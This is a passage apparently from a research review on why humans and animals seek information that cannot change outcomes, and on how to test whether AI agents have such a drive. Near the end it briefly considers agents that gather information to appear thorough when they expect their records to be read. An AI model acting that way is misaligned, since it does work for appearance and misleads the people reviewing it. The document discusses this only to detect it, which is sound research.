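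A game with two lotteries shows more clearly that people have both motives. The player receives the sum of two random prizes but can look at only one of them. Looking at the more variable prize always removes more uncertainty about the total, so someone who cares only about that uncertainty should ignore the lotteries' averages. Of 257 players, 43 behaved this way. Another 45 were drawn only to the lottery with the higher average, as if they wanted to enjoy the better prize, and 127 were drawn to both high averages and high uncertainty. When 140 of them played for losses, they tended to look at the smaller loss.

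In a related game, 90 players each received only one prize and could choose a lottery that revealed it immediately. They were also willing to give something up for this, though only a little, and the effect was statistically significant. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov (2020), in *Neural circuitry of information seeking*, conclude from findings like these that people value information both because it resolves uncertainty and because they give good news extra weight, and that how much each reason matters varies from person to person.

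### Dislike of waiting in doubt

People might also pay for information to end an unpleasant feeling of doubt. Bennett and colleagues built a model in which each person suffers a penalty for time spent uncertain, and it fit 37 of their first 40 participants better than a model that counted only money. In their second experiment, people chose the informative set slightly more often when the cards turned over faster, as we would expect if they wanted their doubt to end sooner.

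Bennett and colleagues point out that a liking for information would predict the same choices as a dislike of doubt. Suppose the wait is always 18 seconds and someone can learn the result 10 seconds early. The early news is worth 1 cent if each second of doubt feels as bad as losing 0.1 cents, or if each second of knowing feels as good as gaining 0.1 cents.

Letting people skip the gamble could help to show whether they dislike doubt or enjoy finding things out. Someone who dislikes doubt should avoid gambles with a long wait, while someone who enjoys finding things out might seek them. The macaques' preference for risky offers is therefore some evidence against the view that they simply dislike doubt, although they may have accepted the doubt for the chance of a large drink.

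The difference matters for whether people value information as an end. Someone who pays to escape doubt or to savour good news is using the information as a means to relief or pleasure, even though it can't change the prize. The behaviour still counts as an information drive. But if relief and pleasure explain most of the human results, those results are weaker evidence about programs, which may have nothing like these feelings.

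### Magic tricks, shocks and regret

People also seek information when they expect no prize. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama, 2020) reviews an experiment in which people saw magic tricks, trivia questions and pictures of food, then decided whether to risk an electric shock to learn the secret of the trick, get the answer or have the food. Some accepted the risk just to know. Several of the brain's reward regions were more active when people accepted a risk than when they refused one, whether the risk was for food or for an answer.

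Another experiment left people with joke pens, some of which gave a small shock when clicked. People clicked more pens when they knew that some would shock them but not which ones. The same happened with unpleasant sounds and pictures of insects. This is hard to explain as savouring, because the best possible outcome of clicking a pen was that nothing happened.

FitzGibbon and colleagues also describe a gambling game in which players decided when to stop and could then find out how much more they might have won. Players waited, exerted physical effort and even paid money to find out, though the information was of no future use and made them feel worse. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* reports more activity in the caudate, a brain region involved in motivation, and in a dopamine-rich area of the midbrain when people chose to see their missed winnings than when they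 declined. The nucleus accumbens, another reward region, showed no significant difference.

The regret experiment counts against the idea that people seek information only for the pleasure it will bring. A wish to end doubt could still explain the result, but FitzGibbon and colleagues favour an explanation from research on addiction, that people can want something strongly without expecting to like it. They think that information, like food or a drug, can trigger such an urge. The urge should be strongest when the information is available immediately, and there is some evidence for this. In one set of studies, people were more willing to hear unflattering things about themselves right away than later.

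The experiments with trivia and magic tricks are less tightly controlled than those with gambles, because an answer might be useful in a later conversation. That possible use could justify some of the risk people take to get it. The lottery experiments rule this out better, because the result of a 20-cent lottery is no use to anyone once the money has arrived.

### When people would rather not know

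People sometimes turn down free information. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov mention people who avoid medical screening and investors who don't check their portfolios when the market is falling. Under Good's theorem, an ideal agent has no reason to refuse free information. The information could even be useful, since an early diagnosis may lead to treatment.

Dread explains these refusals well, because when bad news is likely, finding out replaces a vague worry with a definite one. The brain data fit this account, since activity in dopamine-rich parts of the midbrain rises more at the prospect of information about likely gains than about likely losses. If people were driven only by a dislike of doubt, a frightened patient would be especially keen to have the test.

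However, people sometimes want information even when it might be bad news. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred early information about an electric shock they could not avoid. FitzGibbon and colleagues describe a gambling experiment in which curiosity grew with uncertainty about losses as well as gains. In the 2024 experiment, even people who generally avoided the informative offers tended to value information more when it would resolve more uncertainty.

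A person can therefore want to know something and also fear the answer, and the amount they will pay to find out reflects both motives. Suppose a patient would pay $30 to satisfy their curiosity about a test result but $50 to avoid the dread of a bad one. They would refuse the result even if it were free, and an experimenter who looked only at the refusal would wrongly conclude that they had no wish to know.

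## Whether other animals seek information or only signals of food

In the early 1950s, the psychologist L. B. Wyckoff gave pigeons a white key to peck. During some periods pecking produced food every 30 seconds, and during others it produced nothing, with no signal to tell the pigeons which period they were in. If a pigeon stepped on a pedal, the key turned one colour when food was available and another when it was not. The pedal had no effect on the food, but the pigeons readily learned to step on it, as Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues (2022) recount in *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*. Psychologists call such an action an observing response.

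Wyckoff's pigeons may have benefited from the pedal, since a bird that knew no food was coming could avoid needless pecking. Later experiments mostly removed that benefit by giving animals essentially the same choice as people and monkeys had in the gambling experiments. A light or sound follows each choice, and any food comes after a wait, often of 10 seconds. The light or sound indicates the outcome only if the animal chose the signalled option.

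### How much food animals give up

The most extreme results come from birds. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, offered starlings a signalled option that gave food on 20% of trials and an unsignalled one that gave food on 50%. After ten days, six birds were choosing the signalled option 99.9% of the time, which lost them 60% of the available food. They kept choosing it when the researchers lowered its chance of giving food to 15% and then to 10%, where they lost 80% of the available food.

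When the signalled option had only a 5% chance of giving food, the starlings still chose it about 75% of the time on average, but the birds varied so much that this was not statistically distinguishable from random choice (P = 0.128). Later papers nevertheless cite it as a clear preference. When the signalled option stopped giving food, the birds switched to the other one.

The starlings understood the signals. When they could choose between the coloured lights directly, more than 80% of the time they took the light that meant certain food over the lights that meant a 50% chance of food. They took the light that meant no food only about 5% of the time.

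Pigeons behave similarly. In *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* (Smith, Bailey and colleagues, 2016), pigeons preferred a signalled option to an unsignalled one that gave food on 50% of trials, even when the signalled option gave food on only 12.5%. In another experiment, described in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, one option gave ten pellets on 20% of trials and nothing on the rest, with a signal for each outcome. The other always gave three pellets. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* reports that pigeons preferred the first option, even though it averaged only two pellets.

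Rats are more sensitive to the loss of food. When both options gave food on half the trials, rats in Ajuwon and colleagues' experiment ended up choosing the signalled one 99.8% of the time, and other studies found rats that would give up at least 20% of their food for signals. But González-Barriga and Orduña (2024), in *Rats' performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue*, tested rats in a maze of doors and tunnels meant to resemble natural foraging, where they chose a signalled 50% chance of food over an unsignalled 75% chance only 3.3% of the time. González-Barriga and Orduña also describe a laboratory that found rats would choose a poorer signalled option if the wait was at least 30 seconds, but did not find the preference again with waits of 50 seconds.

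Mice will give up some water to learn in advance whether they will get any. In *Representations of the intrinsic value of information in mouse orbitofrontal cortex*, Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023) trained thirsty mice to choose between two ports that each gave water on a quarter of visits. At one port, an odour revealed whether water was coming. The mice chose that port 78% of the time, and six of them kept preferring it until it gave about 4 to 6 microlitres less water than the other. In *Wouldn't you like to know?*, Thau (2026) reports that several neuroscientists welcomed the study because they can examine and alter a mouse's brain circuits in ways they can't in monkeys or people.

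### Liking the signal for food

An animal can come to like a signal because food follows it. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. It could lead a pigeon to choose the signalled option just to see the light that comes before food, without any interest in information.

The difficulty is that the bad-news light should put it off. Suppose each light is worth the chance of food it announces, so that certain food is worth 1, a 50% chance is worth 0.5 and no food is worth 0. If the signalled option pays half the time, it averages

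$$0.5\times1+0.5\times0=0.5,$$

which is exactly what the unsignalled option is worth. If it pays 20% of the time, it averages only 0.2, and the bird should avoid it.

Conditioned reinforcement therefore needs an extra assumption. *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* notes that in most explanations the bird ignores the bad-news signal. A bird that left trials with that signal out of its average would value the signalled option at 1 and the unsignalled option at 0.5, whether good news came on 20% of trials or 10%. This would explain why the starlings hardly reacted as good news became less frequent.

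*Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice* (McDevitt, Pisklak and colleagues, 2024) reports the most precise test of this type of explanation. In the model it tests, a signal becomes rewarding when it marks a reduction in the wait for food, and more so when the food was in doubt. The model has no adjustable numbers, so the researchers could calculate its predictions before running the experiment. It predicted that pigeons would reverse their preference if making the choice took longer. When a single peck was enough, pigeons chose a signalled 20% chance of food over an unsignalled 50% chance 92% of the time. When they had to keep pecking for about 30 seconds on average, they chose it only 20% of the time. A drive to resolve uncertainty does not obviously explain the change, because the lights gave the same information in both cases.

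A liking for good news also explains the jackpot experiment better than a dislike of uncertainty does, because a pigeon that disliked uncertainty could have chosen the guaranteed three pellets.

An animal that only likes signals of food does not have a general drive to gather information. It will give something up to get information in these experiments because the information sometimes signals that food is coming, but it should have no interest in learning about anything unconnected with food.

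### Liking the end of uncertainty

The rival explanation is that animals find information rewarding in itself, or find uncertainty unpleasant. If so, they should want information most when they are most uncertain. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews conflicting evidence from pigeons, whose preference for the signalled option grew with uncertainty in one study but not in another.

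Macías, Machado and Vasconcelos (2024), in *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards*, tested a different kind of uncertainty. Seven pigeons always got food, but the wait was equally likely to be short or long. One option signalled which it would be. The average wait was always 12.5 seconds.

| Possible waits | Choices of the signalled option | Information | Standard deviation of the wait |
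|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 seconds only | 47% and 53% in two rounds | 0 bits | 0 seconds |
| 10 or 15 seconds | 74% | 1 bit | 2.5 seconds |
| 7.5 or 17.5 seconds | 78% | 1 bit | 5 seconds |
| 5 or 20 seconds | 88% | 1 bit | 7.5 seconds |

Macías and colleagues conclude that information has no intrinsic value for pigeons, because an intrinsic value should not depend on how much the waits differ. This is a good argument against the idea that pigeons place a fixed value on each bit of information. But people and monkeys also valued information about money and juice according to how much the outcomes could differ, not the number of bits, and an intrinsic liking for information that worked this way would produce the same pattern in pigeons. The experiment can't distinguish such a liking from the explanation Macías and colleagues prefer, that in nature knowing about a large difference in waiting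 time is more useful than knowing about a small one.

### Whether animals want bad news

Testing whether animals will work to see a signal that no food is coming should distinguish the two explanations. This signal resolves doubt as completely as a signal of food does, so an animal that wants its doubt resolved should seek both. An animal that only likes signals of food should not work to see it.

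Experiments in the 1970s turned many psychologists against the idea that information is rewarding. When researchers removed the good-news signal, the bad-news signal alone did not keep pigeons making observing responses.

Rats, by contrast, preferred an informative option even when its only sound meant that no food was coming. Ajuwon and colleagues divided 24 rats into three groups and gave them a choice between an informative lever and an uninformative one, each of which delivered food on half the trials. After choosing the informative lever, one group heard one sound if food was coming and another if it was not. A second group heard only the no-food sound, with silence before food, and a third heard only the food sound, with silence when no food was coming. Over the last three of 14 daily sessions, the group with both sounds chose the informative lever 99.8% of the time, the group with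 only the no-food sound 90%, and the group with only the food sound 98.8%. The group with only the no-food sound took longer to develop the preference.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it appears that rats want to know even when the only sound they can hear is bad news, because silence can become a good-news signal. When there are just two possible outcomes, a rat that presses the lever and hears nothing can learn that food is on its way. These rats had evidently learned this, because they spent more than twice as long with their noses in the food tray during the silence as during the bad-news sound.

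The slower learning also has two explanations. Animals generally find it harder to connect food with the absence of something than with its presence, so silence that signals good news would take longer to become rewarding. Or the rats may want both information and good news, with good news having the stronger effect. The result does count against a drive that responds only to the amount of information, because both sounds provide the same amount and removing either should then have had the same effect.

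A clearer test would use information that contains no good news. Rats prefer shocks that come with a warning to shocks that don't, even when they can't avoid either. This is hard to explain as a liking for signals of food, but the absence of a warning may itself be good news because it means the rat is safe for the moment.

### Getting ready for the outcome

Information that can't change whether food comes may still help an animal make better use of the food, by letting it salivate or move to the right place in time. Advance notice can also help with mating. Macías and colleagues describe an experiment in which male blue gouramis, a kind of fish, learned a signal that a female was about to appear. Males that received the signal were less aggressive towards her and had more than ten times as many offspring as males that received none.

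If preparation fully explained the preference, the information would be useful, and the preference would not be evidence of an information drive. Preparation might well explain a preference between options that give food equally often. It is a much less plausible explanation for the starlings that chose a 10% chance of food over a 50% chance, because knowing that a meal was coming would have to make it worth more than five times as much to the bird.

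Bad news could also be useful if it lets an animal stop trying. Bussell and colleagues' mice left the informative port when the odour meant no water, but stayed and licked at the uninformative port. To test whether being free to leave explained the preference for the informative port, the researchers added a cue at both ports that revealed the outcome two seconds before it happened. The mice now left both ports during the wait and came back if they expected water. Eight mice still chose the informative port 81% of the time, so neither getting ready for the water nor being free to leave seems to explain the preference.

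### A foraging rule in the wrong place

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the starlings were following a rule that works in the wild. A predator that sees that its prey is certain to escape gives up the chase and looks for something else. In the laboratory the bird has to wait the full 10 seconds, but it may ignore that wait when valuing its options because it would never normally spend that time.

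Suppose a predator takes time $s$ to find prey, $t$ to chase it and $h$ to eat it, and catches it with probability $q$. If it always finishes the chase, its meals per unit of time are

$$\frac{q}{s+t+qh}.$$

If another kind of prey, caught with probability $p$, shows at once whether it will escape, the predator spends time chasing and eating only when it will succeed, and gets

$$\frac{p}{s+p(t+h)}.$$

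Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that animals also leave out the search time $s$ when comparing two options because it is the same for both. The informative prey is then worth $1/(t+h)$ however rarely the predator catches it. With a 10-second chase and almost no eating time, that is one meal every 10 seconds. Prey that escapes half the time without warning is worth one meal every 20 seconds, so the predator should prefer the informative prey as long as it has some chance of catching it.

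Leaving out the search time matters a great deal, however. If we put it back in, the informative prey is the better choice when its odds are equal to or higher than the other's. When its odds are lower, it is better only if

$$s<\frac{p\,t\,(1-q)}{q-p}.$$

A predator that chooses a signalled 20% chance of food over an unsignalled 50% chance gets more food only if it can find new prey within about 3.3 seconds. If the signalled chance is 10%, the limit is 1.25 seconds. The starlings waited 25 seconds between trials, so they would have got more food from the unsignalled option even if they could have left as soon as they saw a signal of no food. The foraging explanation therefore works well for a preference between options with equal chances of food. To explain the starlings' largest sacrifices, it must also assume that they misjudge search time in a way that could lose them food in the wild.

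Some of the theory's predictions were correct. When the signal came only at the end of the 10-second wait, starlings almost never chose the informative option. The theory predicts this because, if starlings ignore time spent waiting after bad news, a late signal leaves them no such time to ignore. But the other explanations predict it too, because a late signal also leaves no time to prepare, to enjoy good news or to be free of doubt.

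For another group, the researchers removed the good-news light. Those starlings avoided the informative option at first, but came to choose it about 98% of the time. As with the rats, the absence of bad news may have come to signal good news.

Rats are a problem for the original theory, which predicts that an animal will choose the informative option however little food it yields. Ajuwon and colleagues report that researchers working with pigeons have since extended the model to allow for differences between species.

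If the foraging explanation is right, starlings have an information drive only as a side effect of how they estimate the food each option yields. That would not show that they value knowledge as an end. The Zuckerman Institute's *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice* raises the possibility that evolution instead hardwired the value of knowledge itself, much like the tastes in Samuelson and Swinkels' model.

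### The goldfish that did not care

If the preference is a by-product of ordinary reward learning, animals that learn this way should have it. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues tested this with eight goldfish in *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (2025). Goldfish are only distantly related to the birds and mammals in earlier experiments, but they learn from rewards, and signals paired with rewards can influence their behavior.

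Each fish started a trial by swimming to a particular part of its tank, then chose the left or right side, where a screen showed a coloured circle for 5 seconds. On the informative side, one colour meant that a food pellet was coming and another meant that it was not. On the other side, the chance of food was 50% whichever colour appeared. Both sides gave food equally often, so a fish with even a slight preference for information would lose no food by following it.

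The fish did 48 trials a day. For the first 15 days, they could go to only one side on each trial, so that they experienced both. Over the next 30 days, each fish made more than 500 free choices. On average, they developed no preference for either side. On trials with only one side available, they were slower to swim to the informative one.

The fish had learned what the colours meant. They stayed near the feeder when the circle signalled food and swam away when it signalled no food. In a final five-day test that let them choose between the colours directly, they chose the no-food colour over a 50% colour only 17% of the time.

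Ajuwon and colleagues infer that reward learning is not enough to produce the preference, at least in goldfish. The birds and mammals that show the preference may also have evolved a sensitivity to uncertainty that goldfish lack.

A result from the final test weakens this inference. When the fish chose between the colour that signalled certain food and one that signalled a 50% chance of food, they took the certain one only 46% of the time, so they showed no preference for it. Conditioned reinforcement predicts a preference for the informative side only if a signal of certain food is more attractive than a signal of possible food. For these goldfish it apparently was not, and they clearly disliked the colour that signalled no food. Fish with those preferences have no reason to choose the informative side, even if conditioned reinforcement fully explains the choice in pigeons. The experiment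 shows that an animal can learn from rewards without coming to prefer the informative side, but it does not show that starlings and pigeons need more than reward learning to acquire that preference.

The experiment also tested only eight goldfish, so it could have missed a weak preference, though similar numbers of rats and starlings showed strong ones. The 5-second wait may have been too short. Monkeys want early information even when the wait is that short, but the starling and rat experiments used 10 seconds, and mice cared less about information when the wait was shorter. Nobody knows whether goldfish are typical of the tens of thousands of related fish species.

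If goldfish really are indifferent, it may be because they mostly suck up and scavenge food that does not run away, so they have little need to know whether a chase will fail. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* suggests instead that the preference may depend on the pallium, a part of the brain that is much less developed in fish like these than in birds and mammals. Studying more species would help test both ideas. Ajuwon and colleagues propose cuttlefish, which hunt, learn quickly, and whose ancestors separated from ours about 500 million years ago. If cuttlefish sought useless information, the trait would probably have evolved more than once.

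### What carries over to trained agents

A program that learns the average reward of each option would behave much like the goldfish. It would value the two sides of the tank equally, and would choose an unsignalled 50% chance of food over a signalled 20% chance. It would choose like a starling only if bad news counted for less than it should, or if information were rewarding in itself. Learning from rewards may therefore not be enough to give an agent a drive to seek information.

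Natural selection may explain why starlings ignore the time they spend waiting after a signal that no food is coming. Their ancestors could nearly always act on such a signal, so ignoring the wait did them little harm. Training might shape an agent in the same way. Suppose every training task lets an agent abandon a job as soon as a status check shows that the job will fail. The agent may never learn to account for the time it would lose if it had to stay. Given a job it can't abandon, it might then choose a less reliable service because that service reports its progress.

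The starlings did not correct their mistake even though they were hungry and made up to 140 choices a day. Those without a good-news light became more wasteful as they learned. Experience in the laboratory changed what the birds expected from each option, but apparently not how they used those expectations to choose. Developers can change how an artificial agent chooses, because further training can alter any part of its network. For example, a penalty for needless searches made Tang and colleagues' language model search less. An agent whose weights no longer change is more like the starlings, because it can learn that a signal is useless for the task and still choose the option that provides it.

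## How to tell a drive for information from useful exploration

An agent that wants information for its own sake and an agent that seeks it only when it is useful for the task will both open a file that may hold the answer they need. A tester therefore can't learn much about an agent's motive by counting how often it looks. The tester has to set up cases where the two agents would act differently and know how much each look is worth to the task.

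### Answers that arrive too late

The simplest test is whether an agent will give up reward for information that can't change the outcome. An agent that seeks information only for its usefulness won't, so giving up reward suggests a drive. But an agent might also do this because it hasn't worked out that the information is useless, or because it doubts the instructions.

Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, gave students a version of this test. A computer picked one of two urns at random, drew a ball from it, and hid $20 in box A or box B according to the letter on the ball. In one setup, every ball in the first urn was marked A, and so were 60% of the balls in the second. Box A was the better choice whichever urn the computer had used, so knowing the urn could not help students choose. Yet 18 of 23 agreed to pay 50 cents to learn which urn it was before choosing a box.

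Another group first said which box they would choose for each urn, so that they would notice they would pick A either way. Eleven of 21 still agreed to pay. A third group chose a box and could then pay to learn the urn, but only 1 of 21 did. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that the students wanted to feel confident while choosing and had no general taste for information.

This complicates any test with a locked choice, because an agent could give up reward for useless facts before every decision but never afterwards. A tester should therefore offer useless information both before and after the choice. The wait for the outcome may matter too. The students in the third group were about to get their money, whereas the people and monkeys who gave up rewards for early news about gambles often had to wait for the result. When Eliaz and Schotter added a delay before the outcome in a later experiment,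 more students paid, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Another test offers information in the last round, when there is no later choice it could improve. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes a standard version called the Horizon Task, in which a player chooses between two slot machines. The instructions dictate the first four choices, so the player may have seen one payout from one machine and three from the other. The player then gets either one free choice or six. Trying the less familiar machine can improve later choices only when the player has six.

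An agent that explores only to increase its total payout should be more willing to try the less familiar machine when it has six choices left than when it has one. An agent with a drive for information should still give up some expected payout to try that machine on its last choice. Careless or random choices could look like such a drive, so the task includes games in which the player has seen each machine twice. *CogBench* (2024), which adapts the task for language models, counts choosing the machine with the lower average in those games as random exploration. The tester must also work out the expected payouts carefully. One poor payout is weak evidence that a machine is bad, so even an agent without a drive for information may sensibly prefer a machine that paid poorly once to one that paid poorly three times.

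The last round is a good test only if the agent believes it is the last. A language model may expect its user to return with a follow-up question, so the information could still be useful.

### Raising the price

As the price of useful information rises, an agent that values information only for its use stops buying it once the price exceeds the expected benefit, while an agent with a drive for information keeps buying past that point. In practice, purchases usually fall off gradually as the price rises, as they did in the lottery experiments of Bennett and colleagues. Averages can also hide large differences between people. When another 22 people played a similar lottery in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking*, the share of trials on which they chose information they could not use ranged from 15% for one person to 100% for another.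 The test can also use pain in place of a price. In *When knowledge hurts*, people accepted even high pain in nearly half of trials to learn the result of a coin flip early.

An agent may not treat giving up points as a loss, especially if the points exist only in its instructions. The tester can check this by offering a blank note for the same number of points. An agent that buys blank notes either doesn't care about losing points or buys things out of habit, so the number of points it gives up for real information is a poor measure of a drive.

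*Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) measures curiosity as the amount people would pay for information that was useless to them because they had no chance of admission. It then uses this amount as a baseline to help explain how much people paid in other conditions.

### Free answers, bad news and harmful facts

Suppose an agent can give up some reward to open a box, or wait a moment for a screen to show the contents without giving anything up. An agent that seeks information only when it helps with its goals will not open the box, and neither will one that just wants to know what is inside. An agent that likes the act of looking, or looks out of habit, will give up the reward to open it. Impatience or distrust of the screen could also lead an agent to open the box, so the tester should vary the wait and let the agent see that the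 screen is accurate.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) compares two ways for language models to learn about unreliable partners. One model always bought an audit when it was worthwhile, but passed up similar information it could have gained by dividing the work differently. This suggests that the model had learned to run checks, and gives little reason to think it wanted to know about its partners.

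Offering good news and bad news separately shows whether an agent wants information in general or only pleasant information. An agent that values information only for its usefulness will seek neither if both are useless, and one that wants its uncertainty resolved should want both. With only two possible outcomes, however, the absence of bad news is good news, as in the experiments with rats. Eliaz and Schotter avoided this by using three possible chances of winning, each equally likely. Students could pay to learn whether their chance was the highest, whether it was the middle one, or whether it was the lowest. Each answer provides 0.92 bits on average, so an agent that values all bits equally should have no preference among them.

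Most of the students who paid asked about the lowest chance. The answer to that question is reassuring two times in three, so their choice need not reflect an interest in bad news. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* likewise reports that people were more inclined to seek information when they expected it to be favourable. A language model could copy this pattern from human writing, so a preference for good news would not show that the model feels hope or dread.

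An agent that only calculates will refuse even free information if having it would make the agent worse off. An agent with a drive will look if it wants the information more than it minds the loss, but so will an agent that hasn't noticed the harm. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang tests models on time-travel puzzles, with several controls to separate these explanations. Each puzzle has a harmless version that differs in only one paragraph. Some puzzles can't be solved reliably without reading a record, so an agent can't do well just by never reading. Zhang also checks whether agents that have read a harmful record then attempt the change it rules out, which could mean they misunderstood the rule. A reminder on every record stopped most harmful reading in three of the five models. A strong drive should have persisted despite the reminder, so these three models had probably just failed to think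 ahead.

### Two boxes for an AI agent

The two-box game can combine several of these tests. An agent plays a few hundred short games in which one box holds 10 units and the other is empty, and in each game it can pay to see which is which. The tester varies three things:

- whether the agent's choice is still open or already locked
- whether the chance that the left box is full is 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%
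- the price of looking, from 0 to 8 units

In locked games, the agent has always chosen the left box. The messages that reveal the contents are all the same length, so every look takes the same amount of reading. Because the program clears the agent's memory after each game, the answer can't help in a later one. The program reports the total score only at the end, so an agent that doesn't look never learns the result of that game.

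To control for misunderstanding, the tester asks the agent in some games how much it expects to win with and without looking, and whether looking could change its winnings. Asking might affect the agent's choice, so in other games the tester asks the questions in a copy of the conversation, which the agent playing the game never sees. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to ask agents about their search results. In a third set of games, the instructions state the correct expected winnings.

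The table shows the most that four imaginary agents would pay. The percentages are the chance that the left box is full.

| Agent | Open, 50% | Open, 90% | Locked, 50% | Locked, 90% | Locked, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only calculates | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also values each bit at 2 units | 7 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Has a habit of looking, worth 1 unit | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlooks the lock | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

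Two of these agents pay to learn an uncertain outcome after the lock but pay nothing to learn a certain one. The agent that overlooks the lock pays five times as much at 50% as at 90%, because it pays for a benefit it wrongly expects. The agent that values bits pays only about twice as much. If the tester raised the prize to 100 units, the agent that overlooks the lock would pay 50 units at 50%, while the agent that values bits would still pay 2.

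However, an agent might value information more when more is at stake, as people and monkeys seem to. It would then pay more after the lock when the prize was larger, just as an agent that had overlooked the lock would. Telling the agent its correct expected winnings helps distinguish the two, because an agent that had only overlooked the lock should then stop paying.

### Estimating the price of a bit

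For each combination of odds and lock, the tester finds the price $c^*$ at which the agent looks half the time, and then fits

$$c^*=a\,\mathrm{VoI}+b\,I+h,$$

where $\mathrm{VoI}$ is the value of information in units and $I$ is the information gain in bits. An agent that judges usefulness correctly has $a=1$. The number $b$ is the price it pays per bit, and $h$ is what it pays to look even when there is nothing to learn.

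Suppose an agent pays up to 3 units to look in a locked game at even odds and up to 1 unit when the outcome is certain. Then $h$ is 1 and $b$ is 2. When one outcome has a 90% chance, a look provides 0.47 bits, so the agent should pay up to about 1.9 units. If it pays much more or less, the number of bits is probably the wrong measure of what it wants.

The price per bit can also be negative, as Guan (2024) found with Ryan Oprea and Sevgi Yuksel in *Experimental Studies on Information Economics*. People had to guess the colour of a ball drawn from six blue and four red ones, and could get a clue about which group of balls it came from. If one group contains two blue balls and the other contains four blue and four red, the clue provides 0.17 bits on average but is useless, because blue is at least as good a guess as red in either group. The researchers showed the groups on the screen, and people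 used the clues correctly 98% of the time, so errors in reasoning about probability could not explain their preferences.

When clues were equally useful, about two thirds of people preferred the less informative ones and about a quarter seemed to prefer the more informative ones. Guan and co-authors think most people avoided the more informative clues because they were harder to evaluate. An average across many people would have hidden the minority who liked those clues. A tester should therefore estimate $b$ separately for each AI model, and should sometimes offer the agent a small payment to look, to test whether it prefers not to look.

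### Miscalculation, habit, imitation and show

An agent that miscalculates the value of information should give wrong answers when asked what it is worth, pay for it in line with those answers, and improve when the tester corrects it. But correction doesn't always work. When Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities that their partners were reliable, the models fixed some mistakes but made new ones. An agent that keeps buying useless information after such help may just be bad at turning probabilities into choices.

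Zhang, Wan and colleagues looked for where the agents' reasoning fails. They recorded whether agents judged each search result useful, how likely the agents thought they were to succeed if they continued or answered at once, and what they then did. The agents recognized almost all the results from a broken source as useless, but most agents rarely stopped because of this. Misjudging the results therefore can't explain the extra searches. The researchers also compared agents at the same step after they had seen only useless results and after they had seen at least one useful result. An agent that stops only when time runs out behaves the same way in both cases.

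In the two-box game, a habit of looking produces a large $h$ and a $b$ near zero. The habit may also disappear when the agent has to look in an unfamiliar way, such as by moving a counter on a board instead of calling a search tool. A preference for information should persist, provided the agent understands what moving the counter does.

Imitation of human text is harder to rule out. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) studies the curious questions that language models ask in conversation, but a model could ask such questions by imitating people. A tester could check for this by describing the boxes as sealed chests in a newly opened tomb in some games and as two lines in a ledger in others. A model imitating human curiosity should give up more for information in the tomb games. If it gives up the same amount in both, and in many other settings, it has an information drive, even if it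 learned that drive from human writing.

An agent that wants to appear thorough should gather more information when it expects someone to read its records, and less when its instructions say that the user prefers few steps. It may also buy answers without reading them. The tester can check for this by making the agent open each answer in a separate, free step after paying for it. Later use of the answer is a less reliable sign. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports that agents often find unexpected, highly relevant information and then ignore it, so even useful reading may not change what an agent does next.

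These checks can't completely rule out a wish to appear thorough, because training may have rewarded thorough-looking work so often that the agent produces it even when nobody is watching. The wish to impress has then become a habit, which only the tests for habit will detect.

### Diagrams of what is worth observing

All these tests depend on knowing that a piece of information is useless, which is easy with two boxes but hard in an office full of files. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to tell whether information is useless from a diagram of causes and effects, often without knowing any probabilities or payoffs.

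A causal influence diagram has one kind of node for facts about the world, another for the agent's decision and a third for what the agent is trying to maximize, called utility. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent knows that fact when it decides. To find out whether a fact $X$ could be worth observing, we add an arrow from $X$ to the decision $D$ and check whether

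$$X\perp U_D\mid(\mathrm{Pa}_D\cup\{D\})\setminus\{X\}.$$

Here $U_D$ is the utility that the decision can affect, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is everything the agent observes before deciding. The condition means that, given the decision and the agent's other observations, $X$ adds no information about that utility. We can check it by tracing the paths between $X$ and the utility. Observing a fact in the middle of a chain of causes blocks the chain, and observing a common cause blocks the path between its effects. A common effect of two facts blocks the path between them unless the agent observes it or one of its effects.

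If every path is blocked, an optimal agent gains nothing from observing $X$, whatever the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that if some path remains open, there are numbers for which observing $X$ would help. Their example is a program that predicts university grades. In their diagram, a student's school affects the quality of their education, which affects their grade, but gender affects none of these. An optimal program therefore has a reason to look at the school but not at gender.

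In a diagram of the two-box game, arrows run to the payoff from the agent's choice and from which box is full. If the agent looks before its choice is locked, the look adds an arrow from which box is full to the choice. Which box is full also still affects the payoff directly, so the look can be valuable. After the choice is locked, looking can only inform later decisions. If no arrow leads from those decisions to the payoff, looking is useless whatever the prize or odds.

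The method can't identify every case in which looking is useless. In Eliaz and Schotter's experiment, the urn affects which box holds the money, so according to the diagram, knowing which urn is in use could be useful. It is useless in this case because both urns favour box A. Chu and Huang avoid this problem by calculating the value of every action in every possible sequence of events, but that is practical only for small tasks.

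Agents that make several decisions raise another difficulty, because they may forget what they observed earlier. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the method to such agents if they remember the important earlier observations. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, study agents that don't, and prove only part of what a complete method would need. A language-model agent that loses old observations from its context may be in this second group.

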